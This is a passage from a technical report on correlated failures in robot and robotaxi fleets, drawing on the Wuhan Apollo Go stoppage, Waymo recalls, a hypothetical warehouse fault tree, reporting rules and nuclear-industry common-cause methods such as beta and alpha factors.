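Even the number of cars involved in the Wuhan event is uncertain. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, puts it at 80 to 100. If an analyst defined a fleet failure as involving at least 100 robots, whether Wuhan counted would depend on the source.

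The share of the fleet that stopped is also unclear. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Wuhan has more than 1,000 driverless Apollo Go cars, so about a tenth of them would have stopped. But a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, says Apollo Go has only "hundreds of vehicles" across more than a dozen cities, which would make the share much larger.

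Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation, but no official finding on the cause has appeared. In late July, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times, reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu still had not explained the cause or how it had fixed the problem.

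Most unofficial accounts blame a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. An automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped together. 数智研究社 states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped where they were, but gives no source. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If about a tenth of the fleet stopped, the cause could be a network fault in part of the city or a faulty software release that had reached a tenth of the cars. An analyst should record the cause as unknown, then check how much the model's results change under each explanation.

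According to the report in The Star, which relied on unnamed people, China responded by stopping new licences for highly automated vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start test projects or enter new cities. Three agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own programmes. Baidu's service in Wuhan also stopped. The Straits Times, citing unnamed people, reported on 23 July that some cities had gradually begun to issue licences again after an industry-wide review ended in late June.

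Apollo Go's return to Wuhan was also gradual. Residents had posted videos of its cars on the streets since early July, and some of the cars had safety drivers. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, said on 3 August that people could hail them in three districts. FintecDaily found that passengers in one of these districts could complete trips, while others in Caidian District waited a long time without getting a car.

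Measured by lost service, the regulators' reaction did far more damage than the stoppage. A hundred cars standing still for two hours lose about eight car-days of service, while 300 cars kept off the road for four months lose about 36,000. The licence freeze also held back Baidu's competitors, although their existing services kept running. A model of an operator's financial risk would therefore need to include how regulators respond, which a model of blocked roads could leave out.

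### How the definition changes the count

The number of fleet failures depends heavily on whether the definition includes smaller episodes. For example, on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco's Presidio district. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

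The table applies three definitions to this episode and the four already described. Each definition uses a window of one day and an area of one city.

| Episode | At least 100 robots stopped | At least 10 robots stopped | Operator suspended the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout, 20 December 2025 | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |
| Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | Sources disagree | Yes | Yes |
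| Presidio, 4 July 2026 | Probably not | Yes | Not reported |
| San Francisco floods, 18 November 2026 | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| San Francisco storm forecast, 23 November 2026 | No | No | Yes |

The first definition gives one or two fleet failures, the second gives three or four, and the third gives four. The second and third can both give four, but they do not count the same episodes, so an analyst who took the failure rate from one and the failure size from the other would describe a set of failures that did not occur.

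The minimum number of robots is the easiest part of the definition to change later. If the records give the number of robots in each event, an analyst can calculate the probability of 10, 50 or 100 robots failing together from the same data. The harm, the window and the area are harder to change because they determine which stops count as one event. It is best to set these three before looking at the failure rates, so that an operator can't pick the definition that makes its fleet look safest.

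A city concerned about its streets could reasonably define a fleet failure as at least ten robots from one fleet each blocking a traffic lane for 120 seconds or more, with each stop beginning no more than an hour after the previous one. The hour is measured between stops because the shared cause can begin much earlier. In San Francisco, the signals began to go dark five hours before requests surged, so a one-hour window starting at the power cut would have missed most of the trouble. Each record should also include the number of robots operating at the time, since ten robots are 20% of a fleet of 50 but only 0.25% of a fleet of 4,000.

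This definition would exclude a car that parks out of traffic and waits for a technician. A model of recovery costs should count that car, because the operator still has to pay someone to fetch it.

### Why a safe stop can become harmful

When a robot cannot tell whether its next move is safe, stopping usually protects the people around it. One robotaxi that stops on a city street is mostly a nuisance, because other drivers can go around it and the operator can send help. But if many robotaxis stop at once, they can block the roads and leave the operator with too few staff to respond.

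Suppose an ambulance can cross a district by any of ten parallel streets, and a stopped car closes its street. Nine stopped cars always leave at least one street open. If ten cars stop on streets chosen at random, the probability that they close all ten streets is only 0.04%, because some cars usually end up on the same street. With 20 cars, the probability is 21%, about 600 times as high, and with 50 it is 95%.

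Real streets have several lanes, and drivers can mount a kerb or turn round, so the actual numbers would differ. The harm would still grow much faster than the number of stopped cars over part of the range.

The event that stops the robots can also make open roads more important. Calls to San Francisco's emergency number rose by 40% during the blackout, according to GSMinfo. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire. A model should therefore treat a blocked road as more harmful during an emergency than on an ordinary evening.

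Stopped robots also wait for the same remote assistants and technicians, and the technicians may have to drive through traffic the robots have caused.

Telling robots to keep moving is not always safer. If every car crossed dark intersections without requesting confirmation, fewer would block the road, but some might cross when they shouldn't. For many faults, it would be better to leave the traffic lane before stopping. Zhu said affected cars should ideally be able to pull over. A draft mandatory Chinese standard finished in June 2026 requires a vehicle's own systems to control it sensibly when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 数智研究社.

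Workers can walk around one stopped warehouse robot, but a hundred stopped at once could block the aisles that lead to the fire exits.

### What can make many robots fail together

After defining the event, the analyst lists everything that could cause it. A single label such as "power cut" is rarely enough. For a Waymo to wait at a dark intersection in San Francisco, the signal had to lose power, the car had to ask for confirmation, and staff had to be too busy to reply quickly. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios reported, and affected Waymo's own buildings.

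For each of eight shared causes, the table lists the robots the cause could reach, how fast the failure could spread, and some barriers (measures that stop the cause from reaching robots or limit the harm). The speeds are rough and would differ between fleets. "Policy weights" are the numbers in a robot policy that training sets.

| Shared cause | Robots it can reach | Speed of spread | Possible barriers |
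|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | All robots with the same weights that meet the trigger condition | From seconds to months, depending on when robots meet the trigger | Tests in rare conditions, a separate safety controller, a return to older weights |
| Software release | All robots that have installed it | Minutes if every robot updates at once, days or weeks if the operator updates them in stages | A trial on a few robots, automatic return to the previous release |
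| Map | Robots that use the faulty part of the map | Minutes after a new map arrives, or whenever a robot enters the area | Checks against the robot's own sensors, a saved copy of the old map |
| Server or network | All robots that need the connection | Seconds to minutes | Backup servers, a second network, the ability to finish a task or pull over without a connection |
| Remote staff | All robots that ask for help during a shortage | Minutes, as requests build up | Spare staff, fewer unnecessary requests, one instruction for many robots |
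| Environment | Robots in the area of a storm, flood, power cut or crowd | Seconds for an earthquake, hours for a flood | Forecasts, closed zones, a pause in service |
| Hardware batch | Robots with parts from the same batch | Months or years for wear, hours if heat or cold triggers the fault | Inspections, parts from several batches, replacement of suspect parts |
| Attacker | Robots that share a weakness, password or control channel | Seconds through a central server, much slower if the attacker must reach each robot | Signed software, separate passwords, a way to cut off remote commands |

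Some of these causes overlap, so the analyst needs a rule to avoid counting a failure twice. For example, new policy weights usually arrive in a software release. If robots begin to fail soon after they install it, the release is the more useful label, because a slower rollout would have limited the damage. If the weights worked for six months until the first heavy snow, the failure belongs under policy weights, because a slower rollout would not have helped much.

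A barrier can also become a new shared cause. After the blackout, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. In Wang's report on the San Francisco hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the company could now notify the fleet of an outage, so that cars would not need to ask for help at each dark signal. This should greatly reduce the load on staff. But if someone marked the wrong region, or an attacker gained control of the channel, every car that received the message would act on it.

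Barriers sometimes work less well than the operator expects. Waymo updated its software after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, but Engadget reports that the company later had to pause service in Atlanta when another car did the same. San Francisco's floods followed in November. A model should give each barrier a probability of failing, even after the operator believes the problem is fixed.

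The table leaves out decisions to withdraw robots, which matter if the harm is lost service. Such a decision can affect a whole fleet even if no server or car breaks. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents that involved emergency vehicles and construction sites. The company then suspended freeway driving in every state, according to the Los Angeles Times.

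### A dependency graph for a warehouse

An analyst can draw a dependency graph to show how the causes on a list connect. The graph has a point for each component and an arrow from each component to the others it depends on. The analyst starts with the robots, lists the components whose failure would stop them, and then does the same for each component listed. If arrows from many robots lead to one component, that component is a possible shared cause.

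A hypothetical warehouse has 200 robots that carry shelves, 120 in hall A and 80 in hall B. All the robots run the same policy, and each hall has its own wireless network. A server assigns the jobs, and a robot stops if it loses contact with the server for 30 seconds. A backup server can take over, but it shares a room and a cooling unit with the main server. The warehouse has a generator in case the electricity grid fails. When a robot meets something it doesn't recognise, it stops and asks one of two remote assistants what to do.

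The table gives the graph in written form.

| Component | What it needs | Robots that stop if only this fails |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | Its battery, its hall's network, a working server, the policy | 1 |
| Hall A network | Power | 120 |
| Hall B network | Power | 80 |
| Main server | Power, cooling unit | 0, because the backup takes over |
| Backup server | Power, cooling unit | 0, because the main server still works |
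| Cooling unit | Power | 200 |
| Power supply | The grid or the generator | 200 |
| Policy | A sound software release | Up to 200 |
| Remote assistants | A connection to the robots | 0, until robots ask for help |

Both servers depend on the same cooling unit, so one broken fan or pump could stop all 200 robots. The graph shows this with an arrow from each server to the cooling unit. The dependency is easy to overlook without the graph, because an equipment list would show two servers and the operator might assume that they would almost never fail together.

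The assistants are also easy to dismiss because robots can do without them when nothing unusual happens. They matter when many robots meet the same unfamiliar object, just as Waymo's staff mattered when the traffic signals went dark. A graph of only what robots need in normal operation would omit the assistants, so the analyst should also ask what robots need when something goes wrong.

### From the graph to a fault tree

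The graph shows which robots depend on a component but not how likely they are to stop. A fault tree starts with one failure at the top and works down to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. At an "or" gate, any one of the failures below is enough to cause the one above, while an "and" gate requires all of them.

For the warehouse, the top event is that at least 100 robots stop within ten minutes. Each row of the table is one way for this to happen. An "or" gate joins the rows, and an "and" gate joins the failures within a row. The probabilities are invented for the example.

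| What has to happen | Calculation | Probability per day |
|---|---|---|
| The hall A network fails | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| A faulty release is ready, and a trial on ten robots misses the fault | 0.002 × 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Goods arrive in reflective wrapping that the policy doesn't recognise, and the assistants cannot keep up | 0.001 × 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| The cooling unit fails | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| The grid fails, and the generator does not start | 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.00005 |
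| The main server fails for another reason, and the backup does not take over | 0.001 × 0.02 | 0.00002 |

The rows add up to 0.00107 a day, or one such event about every 2.6 years. Adding them overstates the total by a negligible amount, because two of these events could happen on the same day.

Where a row has two numbers, the second is the probability that a barrier fails *once the first failure has happened*. This can differ greatly from the barrier's everyday failure rate. A generator that starts in 95% of monthly tests may be less likely to start during a flood that has cut grid power. The assistants may answer every request within a minute on a normal day but fall behind when 200 robots ask for help at once.

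Without the dependency graph, the analyst might have left out the cooling unit and estimated the probability of losing both servers at 0.00002 a day. Including the cooling unit raises the estimate to 0.00012, six times as high.

The event definition also changes the tree. If the event requires at least 50 robots to fail together instead of 100, a failure of hall B's network is enough by itself. If that network fails at the same rate as hall A's, the total rises to 0.00157 events a day, or about one every 1.7 years. If the minimum is 150 robots, neither network failure is enough alone, and the total falls to 0.00057 events a day, or about one every 4.8 years.

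The operator could get the same reduction for the 100-robot event by splitting hall A's network into two, each serving 60 robots. This would remove the largest entry in the tree, as long as the new networks did not share a switch, a cable or a software update that could stop both.

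## Collecting the records a model needs

The warehouse fault tree used invented probabilities. To replace them with measured ones, an analyst needs records of failures and of the operation during which failures could have occurred. Operators probably have most of these records in their logs, but outsiders have to piece them together from recall reports, crash reports and a few research papers.

### The smallest useful record

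The table lists nine fields, with an invented entry for a robotaxi and the part of the model that needs each one.

| Field | Example | What the model uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and hardware type | Car 412, fifth-generation sensors | The number of robots that a faulty part could affect |
| Policy and release version | Policy 31, release 14, map 208 | The failure rate of each release, and the number of robots with the same latent defect |
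| Location | Latitude and longitude | Which robots a local shock could reach, and which stops belong to one event |
| Operating hours | 14:00 to 15:00, driving | Exposure |
| Conditions | Heavy rain, signals working, network normal | How often a trigger condition occurs, and how often robots fail when it does |
| Start and end of the failure | 14:22:10 to 14:41:55 | Failure correlation and time out of service |
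| Help given | Request at 14:22:40, answered at 14:31:05 | How quickly staff fall behind when many robots need help |
| Harm | One lane blocked, nobody hurt | The loss distribution |
| Diagnosed cause | Network outage, confirmed on 3 June | The probability of each shared cause |

The operator should record the first five fields for every hour that a robot works, even if nothing goes wrong. The other four are needed only when a robot fails.

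The recorded version has to cover everything that can change how the robot behaves, including maps and operating restrictions. After one of its cars entered a flooded road in April 2026, Waymo changed its maps and kept cars away from some roads in bad weather. A record of the software release alone would have missed both changes. Recording versions doesn't have to be difficult, even if they change several times a day. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* labelled every reply to a robot with the version of the policy that produced it.

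Start times should be accurate to the second, with all clocks synchronised. If an analyst counts failures within two minutes of each other as one event, a clock that is three minutes wrong can split that event in two.

Each record should list the diagnosed cause separately from what staff observed at the time, and it must allow "unknown" as a cause. Otherwise staff may guess, and the analyst will not be able to tell their guesses from actual diagnoses. For the Wuhan stoppage, "unknown" would still be the correct entry.

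### Why failure-free operation matters

Suppose that in one month a robotaxi company's old release fails 20 times in 100,000 hours of operation, and its new release fails five times in a 10,000-hour trial. The new release fails two and a half times as often per hour, even though its lower failure count makes it look safer.

The same problem affects joint failures. If ten cars stop in a storm, the analyst needs to know how many were driving in it, because ten is 83% of 12 cars but only 2.5% of 400. The analyst also needs records of storms in which no car stopped, because a model fitted only to the other storms would predict that cars stop in every storm. The same applies to power cuts, server faults and new releases that caused no failures.

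An ordinary database could handle these records. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove 20 hours a day would produce 80,000 hourly rows a day, or about 29 million a year. The operator could store fewer rows by adding up the hours for each combination of release, district and conditions, as long as it also kept the number of robots working at each time.

### What recall reports reveal

When a vehicle maker in the US decides that its product has a safety defect, it must report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports are public and are among the few documents that link a fault to a whole fleet. Waymo owns its cars and can usually fix them with a software update, so its recalls rarely require a garage visit.

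The table covers four of its recalls, with details from NHTSA's Part 573 Safety Recall Reports 25E-034 (2025) on gates, 25E084 (2025) on school buses, 26E026 (2026) on floods and 26E035 (2026) on construction zones.

| Problem | Date of report | Driving systems covered | Stated share with the defect | Events described | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, chains and similar barriers | 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | 100% | 16 collisions, December 2022 to December 2024 | New software, 7 November to 26 December 2024 |
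| Stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 100% | 12 traffic citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025, and one earlier event | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | 100% | One, on 20 April 2026 | Operating restrictions and map changes, 20 April 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | 2 July 2026 (amended) | 3,871 | 100% | At least 13, 11 April to 18 May 2026 | Freeway restrictions, then new software, 16 to 29 June 2026 |

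Each driving system is installed in one car. Many cars appear in several reports, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

The 100% means that every car covered by the recall had the latent defect. Using it as the probability of failure would be a serious mistake. Even if each of the 13 construction-zone events involved a different car, only about 0.3% of the cars with the defect had a recorded failure. In floods, one car in 3,791 had a recorded failure.

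NHTSA's construction-zone report, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), also gives a chronology. On 11 April 2026, one Waymo car drove past signs for a closed ramp into a planned freeway construction zone in Phoenix. On 19 April, five such events occurred in the same city. Waymo's safety staff began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It decided on a recall on 8 June and first reported it on 12 June.

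Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the average was about one event every three days. If the events had been independent and equally likely on every day, the chance of at least one day with five or more events would have been about one in 900. That calculation is rough, partly because Waymo also mentioned "other events" without saying how many. If there were dozens, the two clusters would be much less surprising.

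The clusters probably occur because a road closure is a trigger condition for every car that reaches it. If five cars take the same closed ramp on the same night, they can all make the same mistake without affecting one another. But the report gives no times or exact locations, so an analyst can't tell whether the seven Bay Area cars entered one construction zone within minutes or several zones over a day.

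The report also gives no exposure, so no one can calculate a failure rate from it. The best measure of exposure would be the number of times a car reached a freeway construction zone. Thirteen failures would be a rate of 10% if cars reached one 130 times, but 0.1% if they did so 13,000 times. Waymo's public safety data do not supply the missing exposure. In its release notes for March 2025, Waymo (2025) listed files of driverless miles by location and of individual crashes, but no file that divided the miles by software release.

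The missing exposure data matter even more because of the restrictions on freeway driving, which Waymo did not begin to lift until 25 June. An analyst who saw no construction-zone events in early June might conclude that the software had improved, when the cars were actually being kept away from the hazard.

The school-bus report is more useful because it links the failures to a particular release. Waymo's cars already had a feature that stopped them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so the software sometimes treated a Waymo car correctly waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and made the car drive on. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known event was on 22 September.

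Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while studying an increase in the rate at which cars passed stopped school buses. The company must therefore have had some measure of exposure, but the report does not give the rates. The 12 citations are a poor substitute because they leave out events that led to no penalty, including the first known one.

According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall's software update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. This is worrying, but the update may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the corrected software had been in use for about a year when the investigation began in November 2026, and the fleet had also grown. To find out whether the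 rate fell, investigators would need the number of stopped school buses that cars met under each release.

Closed freeway lanes also remained a problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* puts the number of vehicles at 4,488 and mentions eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. Those three may be another cluster.

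The date of a recall is a poor guide to when the failures happened. The first collision in the gates report took place in December 2022, 29 months before Waymo filed the report. By the time of the filing, the whole fleet had been running the corrected software for more than four months.

NHTSA's form has a space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank for all four recalls. The descriptions of the gates and construction-zone defects mention a cause in general terms, such as failing to recognise the construction zone. Only the school-bus report identifies the software change responsible. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to amend its flood report because the report did not describe the final remedy, but did not ask for the missing cause.

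### A day of faults on 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* contains a rare published fault log for a robot fleet. The researchers recorded working time as well as faults, so outsiders can calculate fault rates from the log.

There were 30 faults on 22 robots that day. Nineteen began with computing or the network, affected 18 robots and lasted a median of 15 minutes. The nine hardware faults affected only six robots and lasted a median of eight minutes, although one lasted 72 minutes. Staff had to restart the robot after five faults. This took between 3 and 11 minutes, except for one restart that ran through the lunch break.

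Faults in the log can strike several robots at once, but only on a small scale. Robots 44 to 47, which stopped together, made up about 4% of the fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also compares the number of packing attempts in the ten minutes before and after 14 of the 19 fault events. The fleet completed 99% as many attempts after a typical event as before it, and 88% as many after the worst one.

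Recoveries can also be linked. In five cases, something blocked a robot's recovery for 5 to 26 minutes, and four of these delays ended at 15:21. The robots may have been waiting for the same repair. This pattern would not be visible in a log that recorded only start times.

The day's log covers just under seven hours and records no failure of the cloud servers or of the single network link connecting them to the robots. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because even if one happened every 2.3 hours on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The researchers' model of recovery also leaves out these shared failures, so neither the log nor the model gives much basis for estimating the risk that all 96 robots stop together.

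An operator also has to define a log's fields carefully, because the fault rate depends on which hours the operator counts. The 660 robot-hours in this log include time when robots were waiting for someone to reset their workspace. On average, only 65 robots were carrying out actions, which amounts to about 450 robot-hours. There was one fault per 22 robot-hours with waiting time included, but one per 15 without it.

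For a fleet risk model, the records should also count a failure as lasting until the robot is working again, since that is when the lost service ends. Robots 44 to 47 stopped at 17:17 and did not work again before the run finished at 18:30. Together they could have lost almost five robot-hours, while the recorded total for all 30 faults was 8.3 robot-hours. The researchers appear to have counted these four faults as over before the robots returned to work.

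### What companies have to report

Most rules require reports of harm or defects, so they capture only some of the failures that a model needs data on. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What has to be reported | Exposure | Software version | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Crashes with automated driving in use | No | Yes, but often confidential | A description of the crash, which may be confidential |
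| US vehicle recalls | Safety defects | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| California stoppage rules | Stops of 120 seconds or more that need outside help | In separate trip reports | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | No | No fixed field | The provider has to investigate |
| US workplace injury rules | Deaths and severe injuries | Employees' hours, but not robots' hours | No | A short description |

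NHTSA's crash-reporting order applies if automated driving was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. As the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) described it in 2024, the order required companies to report some crashes within a day and was due to expire in May 2026. NHTSA replaced that version in June 2025 and gave companies up to five days to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA asks for the software version, but a company can claim that it is confidential. Companies don't have to report a stopped car that nobody hits, so the San Francisco blackout would barely appear in these data.

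California's stoppage reports come much closer to the record a model needs. For each stop of two minutes or more, the operator must report the vehicle's identification number, the start and end times, and the latitude and longitude. The operator must also report whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a bus stop, an intersection or an emergency crew, whether it had a passenger, and how the stop ended. If staff went to the car, the report includes when they set out and arrived. An analyst could use these fields to count how many cars were stopped at the same time and measure how long staff took to reach them.

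The rules do not require the software version, the weather or a diagnosed cause. During the consultation, San Francisco asked that collision reports include the software version, but CPUC chose instead to collect unredacted copies of the federal crash reports, which help only when there is a crash.

Operators also have to report monthly totals for stops of 30 seconds or more, along with the average and median time to resolve them. The resolution times show whether stops are getting longer or shorter, but a monthly total can't show whether 500 stops happened on one evening or over 30 days.

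In the first three months of data, January to March 2025, operators reported every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help. From April, they had to report only stops in which the car needed help. A fall in reported stops between the first and second quarters could therefore come from the rule change.

The rules do not cover every company that appears to run a robotaxi service. Tesla offers rides in California under an ordinary charter permit, which does not require quarterly reports, according to the newsletter Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. The CPUC does not regard these rides as an autonomous service.

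In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and widespread disruption. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act also leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle-approval laws, so its incident reports may add little to a robotaxi model. Providers would also usually not have to report that a hundred robots had stopped if no one was hurt and nothing was damaged.

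Rules for factory and warehouse robots mostly concern injuries to workers. US employers must report a work-related death within eight hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital stay within 24 hours. If all the robots in a warehouse failed for a day but nobody was hurt, the employer could have no duty to report it. There appears to be no reporting rule specifically for humanoid robots. In American workplaces, they come under the same injury rules, and a company that sells them for home use must report dangerous defects under consumer-product law.

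### The argument over confidentiality

Even when a regulator has useful records, outsiders may not be able to see them. California lets operators ask for parts of their reports to be confidential. According to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, an operator that does so should also provide a public copy that replaces each confidential entry with "REDACTED" but keeps the columns, so the public can still see what kinds of data exist.

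When CPUC wrote its stoppage rules in 2024, all reports from its pilot programme were public because no company had claimed confidentiality. In the deployment programme, Waymo and Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, had claimed confidentiality for some information about trips, incidents and complaints, and CPUC postponed deciding whether those claims were justified. The larger services, which offer the best evidence about joint failures, were therefore less open.

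After the December 2025 blackout, Waymo's lawyer at first declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, the company released the number of stoppages but said that this did not waive its claim that its quarterly reports are confidential. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, said in a filing with other city agencies that the city's own records could not give a full picture of how the stopped cars had affected emergency services.

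Waymo wants regulators to judge confidentiality claims one company at a time, because it says a single list of confidential data for the whole industry would be slow and inefficient to draw up. If regulators do make a list, Waymo argues that it should apply only to future reports. It also wants companies with at least three years of driverless service to report once a year instead of every quarter. Quarterly reports already arrive up to four months after an event, and annual ones could take more than a year.

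Operators have a reasonable case for some secrecy. Precise records of where and when cars stop could help a competitor find a service's weak points, or help an attacker learn what makes its cars stop. Waymo and an industry association also told CPUC that the public might mistake routine stops for safety problems. As the blackout showed, people can confuse the number of stops with the number of stopped cars. CPUC replied that the concern was premature, because it could decide later which data to publish and in what form.

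The risk that readers will misunderstand the total is a better reason to publish more context, such as the number of stoppages on an ordinary day, than to withhold the total. For each day, an operator could publish the largest number of its cars that were stopped at once and the number in service, without revealing the cars' locations or software. Outsiders could then see how often large stoppages occurred, but they would need more detail to identify the causes.

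Some of the industry's proposals would have excluded too much data. Before the CPUC adopted its rules, the robotaxi companies Waymo, Cruise and Zoox asked it to collect data only on cars that someone had to retrieve. That rule would have left out more than 96% of the stoppages during the blackout.

### Pooled records in the nuclear industry

The nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem. A nuclear power station usually has several emergency diesel generators, so that it still has power if one fails. The dangerous case is a common-cause failure that disables more than one. A single station might operate for decades without such an event, so engineers have to combine records from many stations to estimate how often it happens.

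The Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The database draws on event reports that power stations must file by law and on equipment records that the industry collects for itself. Analysts read the reports and judge whether two or more failures had the same cause and happened close enough together to count as one event. They then record the cause, what the failed components had in common, how many components could have failed and how many did.

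The last two numbers would be just as useful for robots. Three failed generators mean something different at a station with three than at one with eight. The database also includes components that were damaged but still worked, so analysts can learn from events that nearly became more serious.

Even after years of pooling records, the number of recorded events is modest. An NRC review of emergency diesel generators found roughly 140 common-cause events in the US between 1980 and 2000, and in many of them only some of the generators at a station failed. A robotaxi company relying only on its own records could take a very long time to collect a similar number of large fleet failures.

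Several countries started the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) in 1994 to enlarge the pool of records. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency now runs it. Its first report on diesel generators, in 2000, covered just over 100 events, and by 2018 the exchange had more than 200. Participating countries follow shared instructions for describing events, so that one country doesn't record as "maintenance" the same kind of failure that another records as "human error", which would make the events hard to compare.

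ICDE encourages participation by letting only members that have contributed data use its database. The public gets reports that summarise the causes of failures without identifying individual power stations. The NRC also restricts its event records, partly because some belong to the industry, but publishes estimates calculated from them. Outsiders can therefore benefit from confidential data, but they have to trust the people who classify the events.

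Robot companies could copy much of this. A neutral organisation could hold the detailed records, give access to companies that contribute, and publish totals for each shared cause. Companies whose robots use the same backbone would have a particular reason to join, because one company's failure could warn the others about a defect in their own robots.

A robot database would be harder to run than a nuclear one for two reasons. First, nuclear power stations use similar generators and pumps for decades, whereas a robot policy may change every few weeks, so old failures may be little help in predicting how the current software will fail. Failures caused by power cuts or overloaded staff should stay relevant for longer. Second, there are few large robotaxi companies. If only two contributed, each could subtract its own failures from the published total and learn the other's. To prevent this,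 the organisation would need more members or have to publish ranges instead of exact counts.

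## Estimating common-cause failures with methods from reliability engineering

Reliability engineers have modelled common-cause failures since the 1970s, mostly for backup equipment such as the emergency generators of nuclear power stations. Their models separate failures that affect one unit from failures that affect several. A robot operator could use these models to estimate how often 10, 100 or 1,000 robots will stop together, but engineers developed them for much smaller groups.

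The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (NUREG/CR-4780, 1989) is one of the main American guides. Its definition of a common-cause event would also suit robots.

The guide does not apply the models to joint failures that spread from one unit to another, which need a separate model, or to those whose causes already have their own place in the fault tree. For example, the warehouse's fault tree already had a row for the cooling unit, so an analyst who estimated joint server failures from records that included cooling faults would count those faults twice.

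### The beta factor

Karl Fleming, an American reliability engineer, introduced the beta-factor model in 1975. It assumes that a failure affects either one unit or every unit in the group. If each unit fails at a total rate λ, and β is the share of its failures that come from shared causes, then

rate of failures that affect only that unit = (1 − β)λ

rate of failures that affect all units = βλ.

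Suppose each of two servers fails once every two years and takes eight hours to repair. If β is 0.1, a shared cause stops both servers once every 20 years. Independent failures overlap about once every 2,700 years, so shared causes account for almost all of the risk of losing both.

To estimate β, the analyst counts the events in which exactly k units failed, n_k, for each k up to the group size, m:

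β = (2n_2 + 3n_3 + … + m n_m) / (n_1 + 2n_2 + 3n_3 + … + m n_m).

If many pairs of servers had 90 single failures and five double failures between them, β would be 10/100, or 0.1.

Engineers often have too few records for this calculation, so they use a checklist instead. Part 6 of IEC 61508, a standard from the international standards body for electrical equipment, provides one (IEC, 2000). The analyst scores features such as the physical separation of the units and the differences between their designs, then looks up β in a table. The table's values range from 0.5% to 5% for logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

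*UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) reports that analysts normally use a different scoring system, the Unified Partial Method, for Britain's gas-cooled reactors. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) provides beta factors and checklists for the petroleum industry, both based on operating experience.

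Early American nuclear studies often used a beta factor of 0.1 when they had no better estimate. Drago and colleagues assumed a similar value, 12.5%, for the complex components of a self-driving car. But in their model, a shared cause can disable some of those components without disabling all of them, which the beta-factor model does not allow.

### Alpha factors

Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed alpha factors in the 1980s to include partial failures. Each alpha factor is the share of all failure events that affect exactly k units:

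α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m).

Suppose a delivery company has many depots with four robots each and has recorded 100 failure events. Ninety affected one robot, six affected two, three affected three, and one affected all four. The alpha factors are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. If a depot has two failure events a year, it should lose all four robots 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 times a year, or once every 50 years.

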